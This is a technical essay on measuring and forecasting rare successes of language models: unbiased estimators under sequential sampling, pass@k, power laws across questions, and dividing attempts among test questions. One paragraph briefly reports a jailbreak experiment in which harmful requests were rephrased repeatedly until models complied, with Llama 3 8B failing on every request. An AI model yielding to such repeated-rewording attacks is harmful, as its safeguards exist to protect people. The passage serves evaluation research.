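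The biologist J. B. S. Haldane described a way of counting blood cells under a microscope that stops at a fixed number of cells, and *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945) proposed extending it to other kinds of sampling. In *On a method of estimating frequencies*, Haldane (1945) proved that if sampling stops at the *r*th success, on attempt *K*, the unbiased estimate of the success rate is (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1). The last attempt is always a success, so it carries no information about the rate, and leaving it out gives *r* − 1 successes in *K* − 1 attempts.

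The table shows how this works at a true success rate of 0.01% with no cap. The typical error is the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate divided by the true rate.

| Successes required (*r*) | Expected attempts | Average of *r*/*K* | Typical error of (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.092% | no usable estimate |
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.020% | 290% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.0111% | 35% |
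| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0101% | 10% |

With *r* = 2, the uncorrected estimate, *r*/*K*, is about twice the true rate on average. Haldane's correction removes this bias, but the estimate for any single question remains extremely noisy. Averaging over 41 questions with the same success rate would reduce the typical error to about 45%. Adding questions does not reduce the bias of *r*/*K*.

For *r* = 1, Haldane's formula gives zero whenever the first success comes after the first attempt. The only unbiased estimate is 1 if the first attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, so later attempts don't affect it. A tester who wants an average success rate therefore needs an *r* of at least 2, and preferably 10 or more.

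Dividing total successes by total attempts doesn't solve the problem when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has one question with a success rate of 50% and another with a rate of 0.01%, for an average of 25%. Sampling each until its first success takes about 10,002 attempts for two successes, so the estimated rate is 0.02%. The estimate is far below the average because nearly all the attempts went to the hard question.

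A cap changes the correction only slightly. If a question reaches the cap of *M* attempts with *s* successes, fewer than *r*, its estimate is *s*/*M*. If it reaches *r* successes first, the estimate is (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1). In both cases, the estimate equals the probability that the first attempt succeeded, given how the run ended, so it averages to *p* over all possible runs.

### How the published HumanEval figures were sampled

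Hu and colleagues' HumanEval results don't seem to have this bias. The paper lists the observed rates of six models on two of the questions, and all nine nonzero values are multiples of 1/1,600. The lowest is 0.000625 (1/1,600) and the highest is 0.796875 (1,275/1,600). Stopping at the first or second success couldn't produce the highest value, because the nearest possible estimates are 2/3 and 1. The models therefore probably made a fixed 1,600 attempts at each question, which gives unbiased rates.

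Those attempts can measure the success rate on each question only in steps of 0.06%. The three smallest models scored zero on the harder of the two questions, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on each model's success rate on that question is 0.19%. The film and date results would be too high if they were calculated as *r*/*K* with *r* set to 1 or 2, but the published averages don't show whether they were.

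### Predicting a larger model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models, with 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, to test whether low success rates follow a predictable trend. They trained the first series only on code and the second on a mixture of code and other text. Within each series, the models had similar proportions and were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

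Hu and colleagues arrived at the same formula as in the previous section, *p*(*N*) = exp(−*cN*⁻ᵃ), with the added assumption that one correct answer is much more likely than all the others. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into a straight line,

ln(−ln *p*) = ln *c* − *a* ln *N*.

On these axes, the measured rates for the programming, film and date questions lay close to a straight line, even though the lowest were around 0.001%. Most of those models would have scored zero on a test with one attempt per question.

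A straight line on these axes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the double logarithm shrinks errors at low rates. Doubling an estimate of 0.01% moves its point by only 0.08, while the distance from 0.001% to 0.26% is 0.66. Even the bias from averaging 1/*K* would be hard to see. If every question in a test had the same success rate, 1/*K* would average about 0.012% for a model with a true rate of 0.001%, and about 26% for one with a true rate of 10%. The points between them would still lie almost on a straight line, though one about 18% too steep.

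Predicting the score of a model left out of the fit is a stricter test of the formula than fitting known scores. Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to the six smaller models and predicted the score of the 2.4-billion-parameter model in two ways. The first method fitted one curve to the average score on the whole test, and the second fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the predictions.

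| Test and training data | Measured rate | Prediction from whole-test fit | Prediction from per-question fits | Error of per-question prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | 0.05987 | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | 0.04402 | +2.9% |
| Dates, mixture | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | 0.00352 | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | 0.003112 | +19% |

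The paper's abstract highlights the error of 0.05%, which must be partly luck. If the largest model also made 1,600 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 questions, the standard error of its measured rate was up to about 0.8% of that rate. The other three errors better indicate the method's accuracy.

The predictions also didn't extend far beyond the data. The 2.4-billion-parameter model is only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and training it took about 2.5 times as much computation. This shows that the scores didn't suddenly depart from the curve at the next size, but it gives little evidence about models ten or a hundred times larger. Hu and colleagues name the lack of such tests as a limitation.

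### Why it helps to fit each question separately

Models begin to solve some questions at smaller sizes than others. On the easier of the two HumanEval questions in the paper, the observed success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the harder question, it rose from zero to 0.8%. The rise in a single curve averaged over all questions comes almost entirely from the easy ones until their success rates approach 100%.

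Suppose a test has one easy and one hard question, and both follow the formula exactly. With each successive model, −ln *p* halves on both questions.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 13.5% | 36.8% | 60.7% |
| Hard question | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| Average | 6.8% | 18.4% | 31.2% |

A curve through the first two averages predicts 34.5% for the large model, about a tenth too high. The formula treats the early rise as progress towards 100% on the whole test, but the easy question alone can't raise the average above 50%. Fitting each question separately would give the right answer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the whole-test prediction was also too high in three of four cases.

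Fitting a separate curve to each question requires enough successes on that question, and small models don't succeed often enough on hard ones. For those questions, Hu and colleagues predicted the success rate partly from the model's loss on a reference answer, so the accurate forecasts didn't come from sampling alone. On the film questions, which had the lowest success rates, the per-question prediction had an error of 19%, compared with 9% for the whole-test prediction. A likely reason is that few of these questions had enough successes to fit a reliable curve.

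### Tasks that improved faster than the formula

Hu and colleagues also tested their models on eight tasks that require following an unusual pattern. In one, the prompt shows four dates rewritten in a strange format, and the model has to rewrite a fifth the same way, for example by turning 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!. Each task had 20 questions, with up to 100,000 attempts per question.

On five of the eight tasks, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. The curves were continuous, and with finer measurement the date-rewriting task showed smooth improvement from the smallest model up instead of a sudden start. But on log-log axes the curves became steeper with model size, so a straight line fitted to the smaller models would underestimate the larger models' success rates.

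The other three tasks gave no usable evidence for or against acceleration, mainly because some small models scored zero even with 100,000 attempts per question. On two tasks, the 0.03-billion and 0.1-billion-parameter models never succeeded, which left too few points for a meaningful fit. The appendix mentions other irregularities. For example, larger models seemed to do worse on a task called 2-digits, and scores on a task of restoring reversed words rose slightly more slowly than the formula predicts.

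Hu and colleagues proposed that a task requires an emergent ability if ln(−ln *p*) falls ever more steeply as ln *N* increases. The usual definition concerns abilities that seem absent in small models. Under the new definition, an ability can be emergent even if the smallest model already has a little of it, and a steep jump on an ordinary chart doesn't count as emergence if the underlying rates follow the formula.

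The definition rules out the simplest form of an explanation several researchers had suggested, that abilities emerge because a model must get every step of a many-step task right. If each step follows the formula with its own exponent, then −ln *p* for the whole task is the sum of the terms *cᵢN*⁻ᵃⁱ. As models grow, the steps that improve quickly soon stop causing failures, and the slowest steps increasingly determine the result. Improvement therefore slows relative to the formula, or matches it if all steps have the same exponent. Having many steps can still make a jump look abrupt on an ordinary chart, but it can't produce the acceleration that Hu and colleagues measured.

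Their alternative is that a model has several internal mechanisms for the same task, and its success rate is that of its best mechanism. Suppose one mechanism has *a* = 0.1 and another has *a* = 0.5, and each model is four times as large as the one before.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly improving mechanism | 0.012% | 0.040% | 0.11% | 0.26% |
| Quickly improving mechanism | under 0.000001% | 0.005% | 0.67% | 8.2% |
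| Success rate | 0.012% | 0.040% | 0.67% | 8.2% |

A forecaster who drew unlimited samples from the first two models would still see only the slow mechanism and would predict a success rate of 0.26% for the fourth, about 31 times too low. If such tasks work this way, forecasters need evidence about the mechanisms inside small models as well as their success rates.

A curve with two mechanisms fitted the accelerating tasks better than the simple formula did. This is weak evidence, because the new curve has four adjustable numbers instead of two and was fitted to at most seven models. Hu and colleagues call their test of the hypothesis superficial. They also fitted the curves to results they already had and didn't predict the largest model's score on these tasks.

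### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Hu and colleagues presented their work as the first open attempt to check the HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 that OpenAI had made before training finished. That forecast spanned at least a thousandfold gap in computation, far more than the factor of 2.5 in the PassUntil experiment. Its formula was

−E[ln *p*(*C*)] = *αC*⁻ᵏ,

where *C* is training computation, *α* and *k* are constants to fit, and E is the average over problems.

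This formula takes the logarithm of each problem's success rate before averaging, whereas a whole-test fit averages first. The order matters when problems vary in difficulty. In the example with one easy and one hard question, the averages of −ln *p* for the three models are 9, 4.5 and 2.25. They halve each time, as the values for each question do, so a curve through the first two predicts the third correctly. If all problems share the same exponent, OpenAI's formula can combine easy and hard ones without distorting the trend.

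As in a log-log fit, a single score of zero makes the average useless, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model had solved at least once. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results. The report shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group and describes the forecasts for four of the others as nearly as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. One possible reason is that the formula has performance approaching 100%, while even a good model may keep failing a few problems because of ambiguous instructions or faulty tests.

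Requiring at least one success from every model selects problems in two ways. The first is by luck. Suppose the smallest model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem with a true success rate of 0.01%. It has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and when it does, the average observed rate is about 0.105%, ten times too high. Keeping only the problems where the model happened to succeed makes small models look better than they are, which flattens the fitted curve and leads to forecasts that are too low for large models. The effect is small for problems with many successes, so taking enough samples limits it.

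More attempts at the selected problems can't make up for excluding the problems that small models almost never solve. Sudden gains are most likely to appear on those excluded problems, so an accurate forecast on the rest can't show whether such gains occur. OpenAI hypothesised that its formula holds for every HumanEval problem, but tested this only on problems where success rates were high enough to measure.

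Sampling until the first success is well suited to OpenAI's formula, even though it estimates *p* itself badly. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) shows that if the first success comes at attempt *K*, an unbiased estimate of ln *p* is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*K* − 1)),

or zero if the first attempt succeeds. It is the only unbiased estimate of ln *p* under this stopping rule. For rare successes, its standard deviation is about 1.28 however small *p* is, which corresponds to a factor of 3.6 in the success rate. Averaged over 25 problems, roughly the size of OpenAI's groups, the standard error falls to about 0.26, or a factor of 1.3. One success per problem can thus give a useful average of the logarithms, with no need to drop a problem because an early batch of attempts all failed. But the method needs unlimited patience, because stopping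 at a cap leaves some problems without an estimate and brings the selection back.

### Later tests of the formula

Three studies from late 2025 developed these ideas, though none repeated the PassUntil experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues studied the Pythia family of models and cite OpenAI's forecast and Hu and colleagues' paper as motivation. They measured pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a question succeeds, and fitted its negative logarithm as a constant plus a power of training computation.

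The constant puts a ceiling on the score, whereas Hu and colleagues' formula has none. For single attempts at GSM8K problems, the fitted constant was about 2, which implies that even unlimited computation would raise the success rate only to about 14%. The problems themselves probably don't impose this ceiling, since OpenAI reports a score of 92% for GPT-4, although its training data included part of GSM8K's training set. The ceiling may come from averaging over questions of mixed difficulty, which also made the early rise misleading in the two-question example. With 100 attempts per question, the constant fell to about zero, probably because many of the harder questions then began to contribute to the score. On the more difficult MATH problems, the constant was still about 0.45 with 10,000 attempts, which implies a ceiling of 64%.

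Schaeffer and colleagues estimated pass@*k* from a number of attempts that didn't depend on the results. If a question has *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is the share of all groups of *k* attempts, drawn from those *n*, that contain at least one success. This is unbiased when the tester fixes *n* beforehand. Applied to PassUntil's counts, it would have the same bias as *r*/*K*, because for *k* = 1 it is *s*/*n*, which is the same formula.

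Krajewski and colleagues studied larger models, and their forecasts from the same kind of curve had an average relative error of 5% on HumanEval, 10% on GSM8K and 13% on LBPP, another programming test. The absolute error on LBPP was 1.5 percentage points, but the scores were low. Krajewski and colleagues also extended the formula to repeated attempts at HumanEval problems, adding a term for the number of attempts and another that lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on training. The extended formula predicted held-out results with an average relative error of 8%. These errors are similar to those for Hu and colleagues' smaller models, but the larger models had much higher success rates.

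At lower rates, the number of attempts still limits what can be checked. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts pass@10,000 from dozens to hundreds of attempts per problem. It gives each new attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, so harder problems get more attempts, as in PassUntil. But the reference measurements could not resolve single-attempt success rates below 0.01%, so the predictions couldn't be checked precisely in that range.

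## Dividing attempts among test questions

On a test of 100 questions, a model with an average success rate of 0.1% may succeed 0.1% of the time on every question, or 10% of the time on one question and almost never on the other 99. With 100 attempts per question, the model averages ten successes in either case. They are spread over nine or ten questions in the first case and are all on the same question in the second.

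How successes are spread across questions matters for claims about emergence. A low success rate that is similar across questions suggests a weak general skill, which might be stronger in larger models. Success on a single question may only mean that the answer was in the training data or is easy to guess.

A single answer is weak evidence of a question's success rate, even when successes are common. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that questions with a wrong sampled answer had success rates anywhere from 0% to 100%. When they used the correctness of one answer to forecast whether Qwen3-8B would solve a MATH-500 question within 64 attempts, the mean squared error was 0.154, or a typical error of 39 percentage points.

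### Two sources of error in an average

Suppose a tester draws *m* questions at random from some kind of task and takes *n* attempts at each. Let *pᵢ* be the success rate on question *i*. The observed average varies from test to test because the tester may draw unusually easy or hard questions, and because attempts at any question succeed or fail by chance. For one question, the draw contributes a variance of Var(*pᵢ*) and the attempts contribute E[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)]/*n*. Averaging over *m* questions divides both by *m*:

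Var(test average) = Var(*pᵢ*)/*m* + E[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)]/(*mn*).

More attempts at the same questions reduce only the part that contains *n*, while new questions reduce both parts. With one attempt per question, the two parts add up to *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*m*, where *p̄* is the average success rate, so how much the questions differ doesn't affect the precision.

The table shows the standard error of the average for 10,000 attempts and an average success rate of 0.1%. In the last column, the model succeeds 10% of the time on one in every 100 questions of this kind and never on the rest.

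| Questions × attempts at each | Every question at 0.1% | One question in 100 at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1,000 | 0.032% | 0.316% |
| 100 × 100 | 0.032% | 0.104% |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.032% | 0.043% |
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.032% | 0.032% |

How the attempts are divided makes no difference if the questions are all equally hard. If their difficulty varies a lot, 100 questions are too few. Even with unlimited attempts at each question, the standard error would be about 0.1%, as large as the success rate, because 37% of such 100-question tests contain no question the model can solve.

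A tester can account for both the differences between questions and the chance variation between attempts at the same question by calculating the observed success rate for each question, taking the standard deviation of those rates and dividing by √*m*, where *m* is the number of questions. The simpler formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which pools all *N* attempts, ignores the differences between questions.

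### Claims about a test and claims about a kind of task

The right standard error depends on the claim. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, distinguishes claims about the questions in the test from claims about the wider population they represent. For a published benchmark, or a comparison of two models on the same questions, a repeat of the test would use the same questions, so choosing the questions adds no error and only the variance from attempts remains. Miller's paper on error bars treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so the standard error also includes the variance from choosing them.

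Ye gives the extreme example of a model that always solves half the questions and never solves the others. Its score on that test is 50% every time, with no error. The usual formula would still give a nonzero standard error, which makes sense only for new questions of the same kind. Real tests can come fairly close to this. Ye fitted a distribution of success rates to data from Brown and colleagues' repeated-sampling experiments and looked at the share of questions with at least a given number of successes. With 128 attempts per question, chance in the attempts typically accounted for only about 6% of the variance in that share, and differences between questions accounted for the rest.

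Pooling all attempts can therefore give the wrong interval for either kind of claim. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found that in repeated programming tests the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. When successes are rare, the pooled interval is nearly right for the same questions but can be far too narrow for new ones. In the example of one question at 10% and 99 at zero, 100 attempts at each question give a pooled standard error of 0.032%. The correct value is 0.030% for those 100 questions and 0.104% for that kind of task in general.

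Many different questions are needed to support a claim about a kind of task, such as that models below some size cannot add five-digit numbers. If a chart only reports how a model family did on HumanEval, more attempts at the same 164 problems can make it as precise as needed.

### Pass@k and its unbiased estimate

Pass@*k*, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for a question with success rate *p*, can differ between models with the same average success rate. For example, two models both average 0.1% if one has a success rate of 0.1% on every question and the other has a rate of 10% on one question in 100 and zero on the rest. At *k* = 1,000, the first model solves 63% of the questions on average, and the second solves 1%.

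The obvious estimate of pass@*k* replaces *p* with the observed success rate, *c*/*n*, where *c* is the number of successes in *n* attempts. This estimate is too low on average. If *p* is 10% and *n* and *k* are both 10, the true value is 65%, but the estimate averages 49%. Most of the shortfall comes from tests with no successes, where the estimate is zero.

The unbiased estimate based on groups of *k* attempts comes from Chen and colleagues (2021), in the paper that presented HumanEval. As a formula, it is

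1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. For example, 2 successes in 10 attempts give 1 − 56/120, or 53%, for *k* = 3. The estimate is unbiased because any group of *k* attempts, chosen without looking at the results, fails completely with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging over all groups keeps that expected value and reduces the noise.

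The formula works only when *n* is at least *k*, since a tester cannot choose 1,000 attempts from 16. When *n* equals *k*, there is only one possible group of *k* attempts, so the estimate for a question is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. This estimate is still unbiased, but a tester needs many questions, or more attempts at each, to get a precise average.

### Why the average follows a power law

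Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of average pass@*k* often falls as a power of *k*. Once *k* is large, this quantity almost equals the average probability that all *k* attempts at a question fail. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this seems to contradict basic probability. If each attempt at a single question succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power of *k*.

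They examined Brown and colleagues' records for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The negative logarithm of pass@*k* fell exponentially on each problem, as the formula predicts, but the negative logarithm of the average pass@*k* across problems followed a power law. This happens because problems with success rates well above 1/*k* have almost certainly been solved by attempt *k*, so nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with lower rates. As *k* grows, the average depends on harder and harder problems.

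Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, with 900 at a success rate of 10%, 90 at 1%, nine at 0.1% and one at 0.01%.

| Attempts per question (*k*) | Average failure rate | Failure rate on a question at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.42% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | practically zero |

Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts, *k*, cuts the average failure rate by a factor of about ten, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. At 1,000 attempts, the ten hardest questions account for nearly all the failures.

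More generally, suppose the density of questions with success rate *p* is close to *C* × *p*ᵇ⁻¹ when *p* is small. The average failure rate is the integral of (1 − *p*)ᵏ times this density. Since (1 − *p*)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ for small *p*, the integral for large *k* is approximately

*C* Γ(*b*) *k*⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse as well, under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law with exponent *b* for all large *k*, the distribution of success rates must have this shape near zero. The smaller *b* is, the more questions have tiny success rates, and the more slowly extra attempts help.

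The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in an earlier experiment, which tried to make several models answer harmful requests by repeatedly varying the wording. That model's failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request succeeded against it within the attempts allowed, so no group of very hard requests slowed the decline in the average failure rate.

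The exponent is hard to estimate because the questions that determine it are the most likely to have no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fitted a distribution of success rates in which the share of questions with rates below 1/n, where n is the number of attempts, matched the share with no successes. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about one-tenth the relative error of a straight-line fit to the logarithms. Matching that improvement by sampling alone would have taken 100 to 10,000 times as much computation.

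### Forecasting pass@k with a beta distribution

Forecasting pass@*k* for a *k* larger than *n*, the number of attempts per question, requires an assumption about the success rates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* criticises the common method, which estimates pass@*k* for each *k* up to *n*, fits a straight line to the logarithms and extends it. Ordinary regression assumes that the points have independent errors, but these points all come from the same attempts. The errors also differ in size, and the power law that the line represents may hold only for larger values of *k* than the tester can observe.

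The paper instead assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, *α* and *β*, and an average of *α*/(*α* + *β*). If a question's success rate comes from this distribution, the probability of *c* successes in *n* attempts is

C(*n*, *c*) × B(*c* + *α*, *n* − *c* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*),

where B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The method chooses the *α* and *β* that make the counts from all the questions as probable as possible. It then predicts a failure rate of B(*α*, *β* + *k*)/B(*α*, *β*) after *k* attempts. Questions with no successes need no special treatment, and the number of attempts may differ between questions.

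With an average success rate of 0.1%, pass@1,000 is 50% if *α* = 1 but 21% if *α* = 0.1, because the smaller value gives far more questions a success rate close to zero. Fitting the curve means inferring *α* from the pattern of successes.

The paper tested forecasts for *k* up to 1,000 against records of 10,000 attempts per question. With 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 for each of 128 MATH problems, its forecasts were much closer to the measured curves than regression's were. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the older methods'. Regression sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%, which the researchers capped at 100% before calculating its error. Schaeffer and colleagues' method did better than uncapped regression but consistently underestimated pass@*k* at large *k*.

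### Sending attempts to the hardest questions

Under the paper's rule, each new attempt goes to the question with the fewest successes. If questions tie, the attempt goes to the one with the fewest attempts. Unlike PassUntil, the rule returns to solved questions once every question has at least one success.

This rule helps most when a test has many easy questions and a few hard ones. In a simulation with 64 questions, 256 total attempts and success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, it reduced the mean squared error of the forecast for *k* = 1,000 from 0.000017 to 0.000006. According to the paper, the rule has little or no advantage when most questions are hard, because there are few easy questions from which to save attempts. This is usually the case for small models on difficult tests, so they can gain little from the rule. The paper also reports that the benefit of the rule alone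 was difficult to isolate on the real data.

Sampling the hardest questions most is also wrong for some purposes. The paper derives the best division for a simple estimate of pass@*k*, assuming that the tester knows the success rates and can take many attempts. The number of attempts at a question should be proportional to

√(*p*(1 − *p*)²ᵏ⁻¹).

This expression is largest when *p* = 1/(2*k*). For *k* = 1,000, the most attempts should go to questions with success rates of about 1 in 2,000. For *k* = 1, the ordinary average, the most attempts should go to questions with success rates near 50%, and very few to questions that the model almost never solves. A tester who wants a precise average would therefore concentrate on the questions where successes occur, which is the opposite of what the rule does.

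Because the rule stops sampling a question after a success, it also makes the observed rates *c*/*n* too high on average, as PassUntil does. The beta fit avoids this bias because the rule depends only on earlier results, which the likelihood already takes into account.

A third approach divides attempts so as to solve as many questions as possible. Yang and colleagues describe methods that give the next attempt to the question where it is most likely to add a new solution. These methods soon stop sampling questions with tiny success rates, which makes sense for a company paying for computation but leaves those rates unmeasured.

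### Why a few attempts at many questions are not enough

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, asked how much *n* attempts per question can reveal about pass@*k* when *k* is larger than *n*, without assuming a beta distribution or any other shape. They imagined testing an unlimited number of random questions this way and recording how often each possible number of successes occurs.

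These records determine the averages of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *p*ⁿ, called the first *n* moments of the distribution. One attempt per question gives only the average success rate. A second attempt adds the average of *p*², because two attempts at the same question both succeed with probability *p*², which is enough to calculate Var(*pᵢ*). But the failure rate after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which involves powers of *p* up to *pᵏ*. If *k* is larger than *n*, the records usually don't determine this failure rate, however many questions the tester adds.

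With only two attempts per question, models with very different pass@1,000 can be indistinguishable. Suppose one model has a success rate of 10% on 1% of questions and zero on the rest, while another has a rate of 19.9% on about 0.25% of questions and 0.05% on the rest. Both have an average success rate of 0.1% and the same average squared success rate. They are therefore expected to get zero, one and two successes on the same proportions of questions, so even testing a million questions would not tell them apart. Yet pass@1,000 is 1% for the first model and about 40% for the second.

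Singh and Singh applied the idea to Brown and colleagues' records of 10,000 attempts per question. For each case, they calculated the lowest and highest failure rates at *k* = 1,000 compatible with the results of 16 or 64 attempts per question.

| Model and test | From the full records | Possible range with 16 attempts | Ratio of highest to lowest | Possible range with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
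| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 | 71.3% |

The ranges at 16 attempts are wide mostly because of questions with success rates between about 1/*k* and 1/*n*. A question with a rate of 0.3%, for instance, has a 95% chance of no success in 16 attempts and a 95% chance of at least one in 1,000. Adding questions with the same mix of difficulty wouldn't narrow the ranges, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited supply.

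The narrow ranges at 64 attempts don't mean that a real test with 64 attempts at each of 128 questions would be as precise, because the tester wouldn't know exactly how often each number of successes occurs. Singh and Singh also give a deliberately cautious 95% interval that allows for this. For Llama 3 8B on MATH with 16 attempts at each question, it typically runs from practically zero to 42%.

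These results show how much a forecast made with a beta distribution may depend on the assumed shape, though they don't rule out such forecasts. On GSM8K, Llama 3 70B had an observed success rate of 0.13% on one question and above 20% on all the others. A beta distribution cannot represent a single hard question so far from the rest. Singh and Singh's fit predicted a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts, while the full records gave an estimate of 0.21% (interval 0.09% to 0.38%). According to Singh and Singh, giving hard questions more attempts still requires assumptions, although it can make a forecast more accurate if those assumptions hold.

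### The share of questions a model can ever solve

Some claims are about the share of questions on which a model's success rate is above zero, which researchers sometimes call the model's reasoning boundary. Ye shows that attempts can only give a lower bound on this share. If the grader is right, one success shows that a question's rate is above zero, but no finite number of attempts can show that an unsolved question's rate is exactly zero.

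Ye illustrates this with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters and a version of it given further reinforcement learning. Both models made 128 attempts at each of 1,060 mathematics problems. The original solved 89.06% of the problems at least once, and the further-trained model solved 87.08%. The share each could ever solve is therefore between 89.06% and 100% for the original and between 87.08% and 100% for the further-trained model. Because these ranges overlap, the further-trained model's lower score is not evidence that it lost the ability to solve any problem.

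Other shares, such as the share of problems that a model solves in at least half of its attempts, are much easier to measure. Ye's 95% interval for this share was 57% to 65% for the original model and 67% to 72% for the trained one. The trained model's share was between 1.5 and 15.6 percentage points higher, so it was more reliable on these problems.

The share of questions a model can ever solve is a poor measure of ability, because it is 100% for every model if the sampling software discards no tokens. The two models in Ye's example ran with a setting that discards unlikely tokens. This could make some answers impossible, but the share would then depend partly on the software. Ye suggests giving a question full credit if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold and proportional credit if it falls below. With a threshold of 1%, this measure is always between 1 and 1.6 times pass@100.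 Ye advises against setting the threshold so low that guessing would reach it.

### Dividing 100,000 attempts

Suppose a small model has a success rate of 5% on 1% of the questions of some kind, 0.5% on another 10%, and practically zero on the remaining 89%. Its average success rate is 0.1%. A tester who doesn't know these rates can make 100,000 attempts. If a script can generate new questions freely, the main choices are as follows.

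| Questions × attempts at each | Standard error for the kind of task | Standard error for these questions | Chance that a question at 0.5% has a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1,000 | 0.052% | 0.010% | 99% |
| 1,000 × 100 | 0.019% | 0.010% | 39% |
| 10,000 × 10 | 0.011% | 0.010% | 5% |
| 100,000 × 1 | 0.010% | 0.010% | 0.5% |

One attempt at each of 100,000 questions gives the most precise average success rate for the kind of task, but doesn't show how the rate varies from question to question. Ten attempts at each of 10,000 questions give an average that is nearly as precise. With 1,000 attempts at each of 100 questions, the tester would learn a lot about each question, but the average would have a relative error of about 50%.

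A sensible compromise is to spend half the attempts on many questions and half on a small subset of them. Ten attempts at each of 5,000 questions give the average success rate a standard error of 0.016 percentage points. The tester can then pick 100 of those questions at random, since choosing them by their earlier results would bias the selection, and make another 500 attempts at each. About ten of the 100 would have at least one success in those further attempts. If the model instead had a success rate of 0.1% on every question, about 39 would, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

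If the test has a fixed set of 100 questions, the simplest plan is to make 1,000 attempts at each. Suppose the model solves one question in 5% of attempts, ten questions in 0.5% of attempts, and the other 89 never. Equal division produces about 100 successes, so the estimated average success rate on this test has a relative error of about 10%. It also allows unbiased estimates of pass@*k* for any *k* up to 1,000.

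The rule that favours questions with the fewest successes would use about 2,000 attempts in total to get one success on each of the eleven solvable questions. It would then divide the other 98,000 among the 89 unsolved questions, giving each about 1,100 attempts instead of 1,000. This would lower the 95% upper limit on each unsolved question's success rate only from 0.30% to 0.27%, and the test would yield eleven successes instead of about 100. For a small model that fails most of the questions, equal division is clearly better.

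## Estimating low success rates without waiting for full successes

A question with a success rate of one in a billion will almost certainly produce no successes in 100,000 attempts, however a tester divides them. Getting 100 successes would take about 100 billion attempts. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence other than complete successes. They compute the probability of a known answer, give credit for part of a task, steer sampling towards success and correct for the steering, or train small models further and watch how the scores change. These methods can take far less computation than plain sampling, but some produce a precise estimate of something other than the success rate.

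### The probability of a known answer

A tester who knows the right answer can calculate the model's chance of producing it without waiting for a success. The tester appends the answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole text and reads off the probability of each token in the answer. The product of these probabilities is the chance of sampling exactly that answer, which was 1 in 1,024 in the earlier addition problem. The calculation takes no longer when the chance is one in a billion. Because the products get so small, researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, and the sum is the log-likelihood of the reference answer.

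If the grader accepts only one sequence of tokens, the success rate on a question is the probability of that sequence, calculated with the same temperature and other settings as the sampling it replaces. Averaging these probabilities over many questions removes the random error from the attempts, so the only remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

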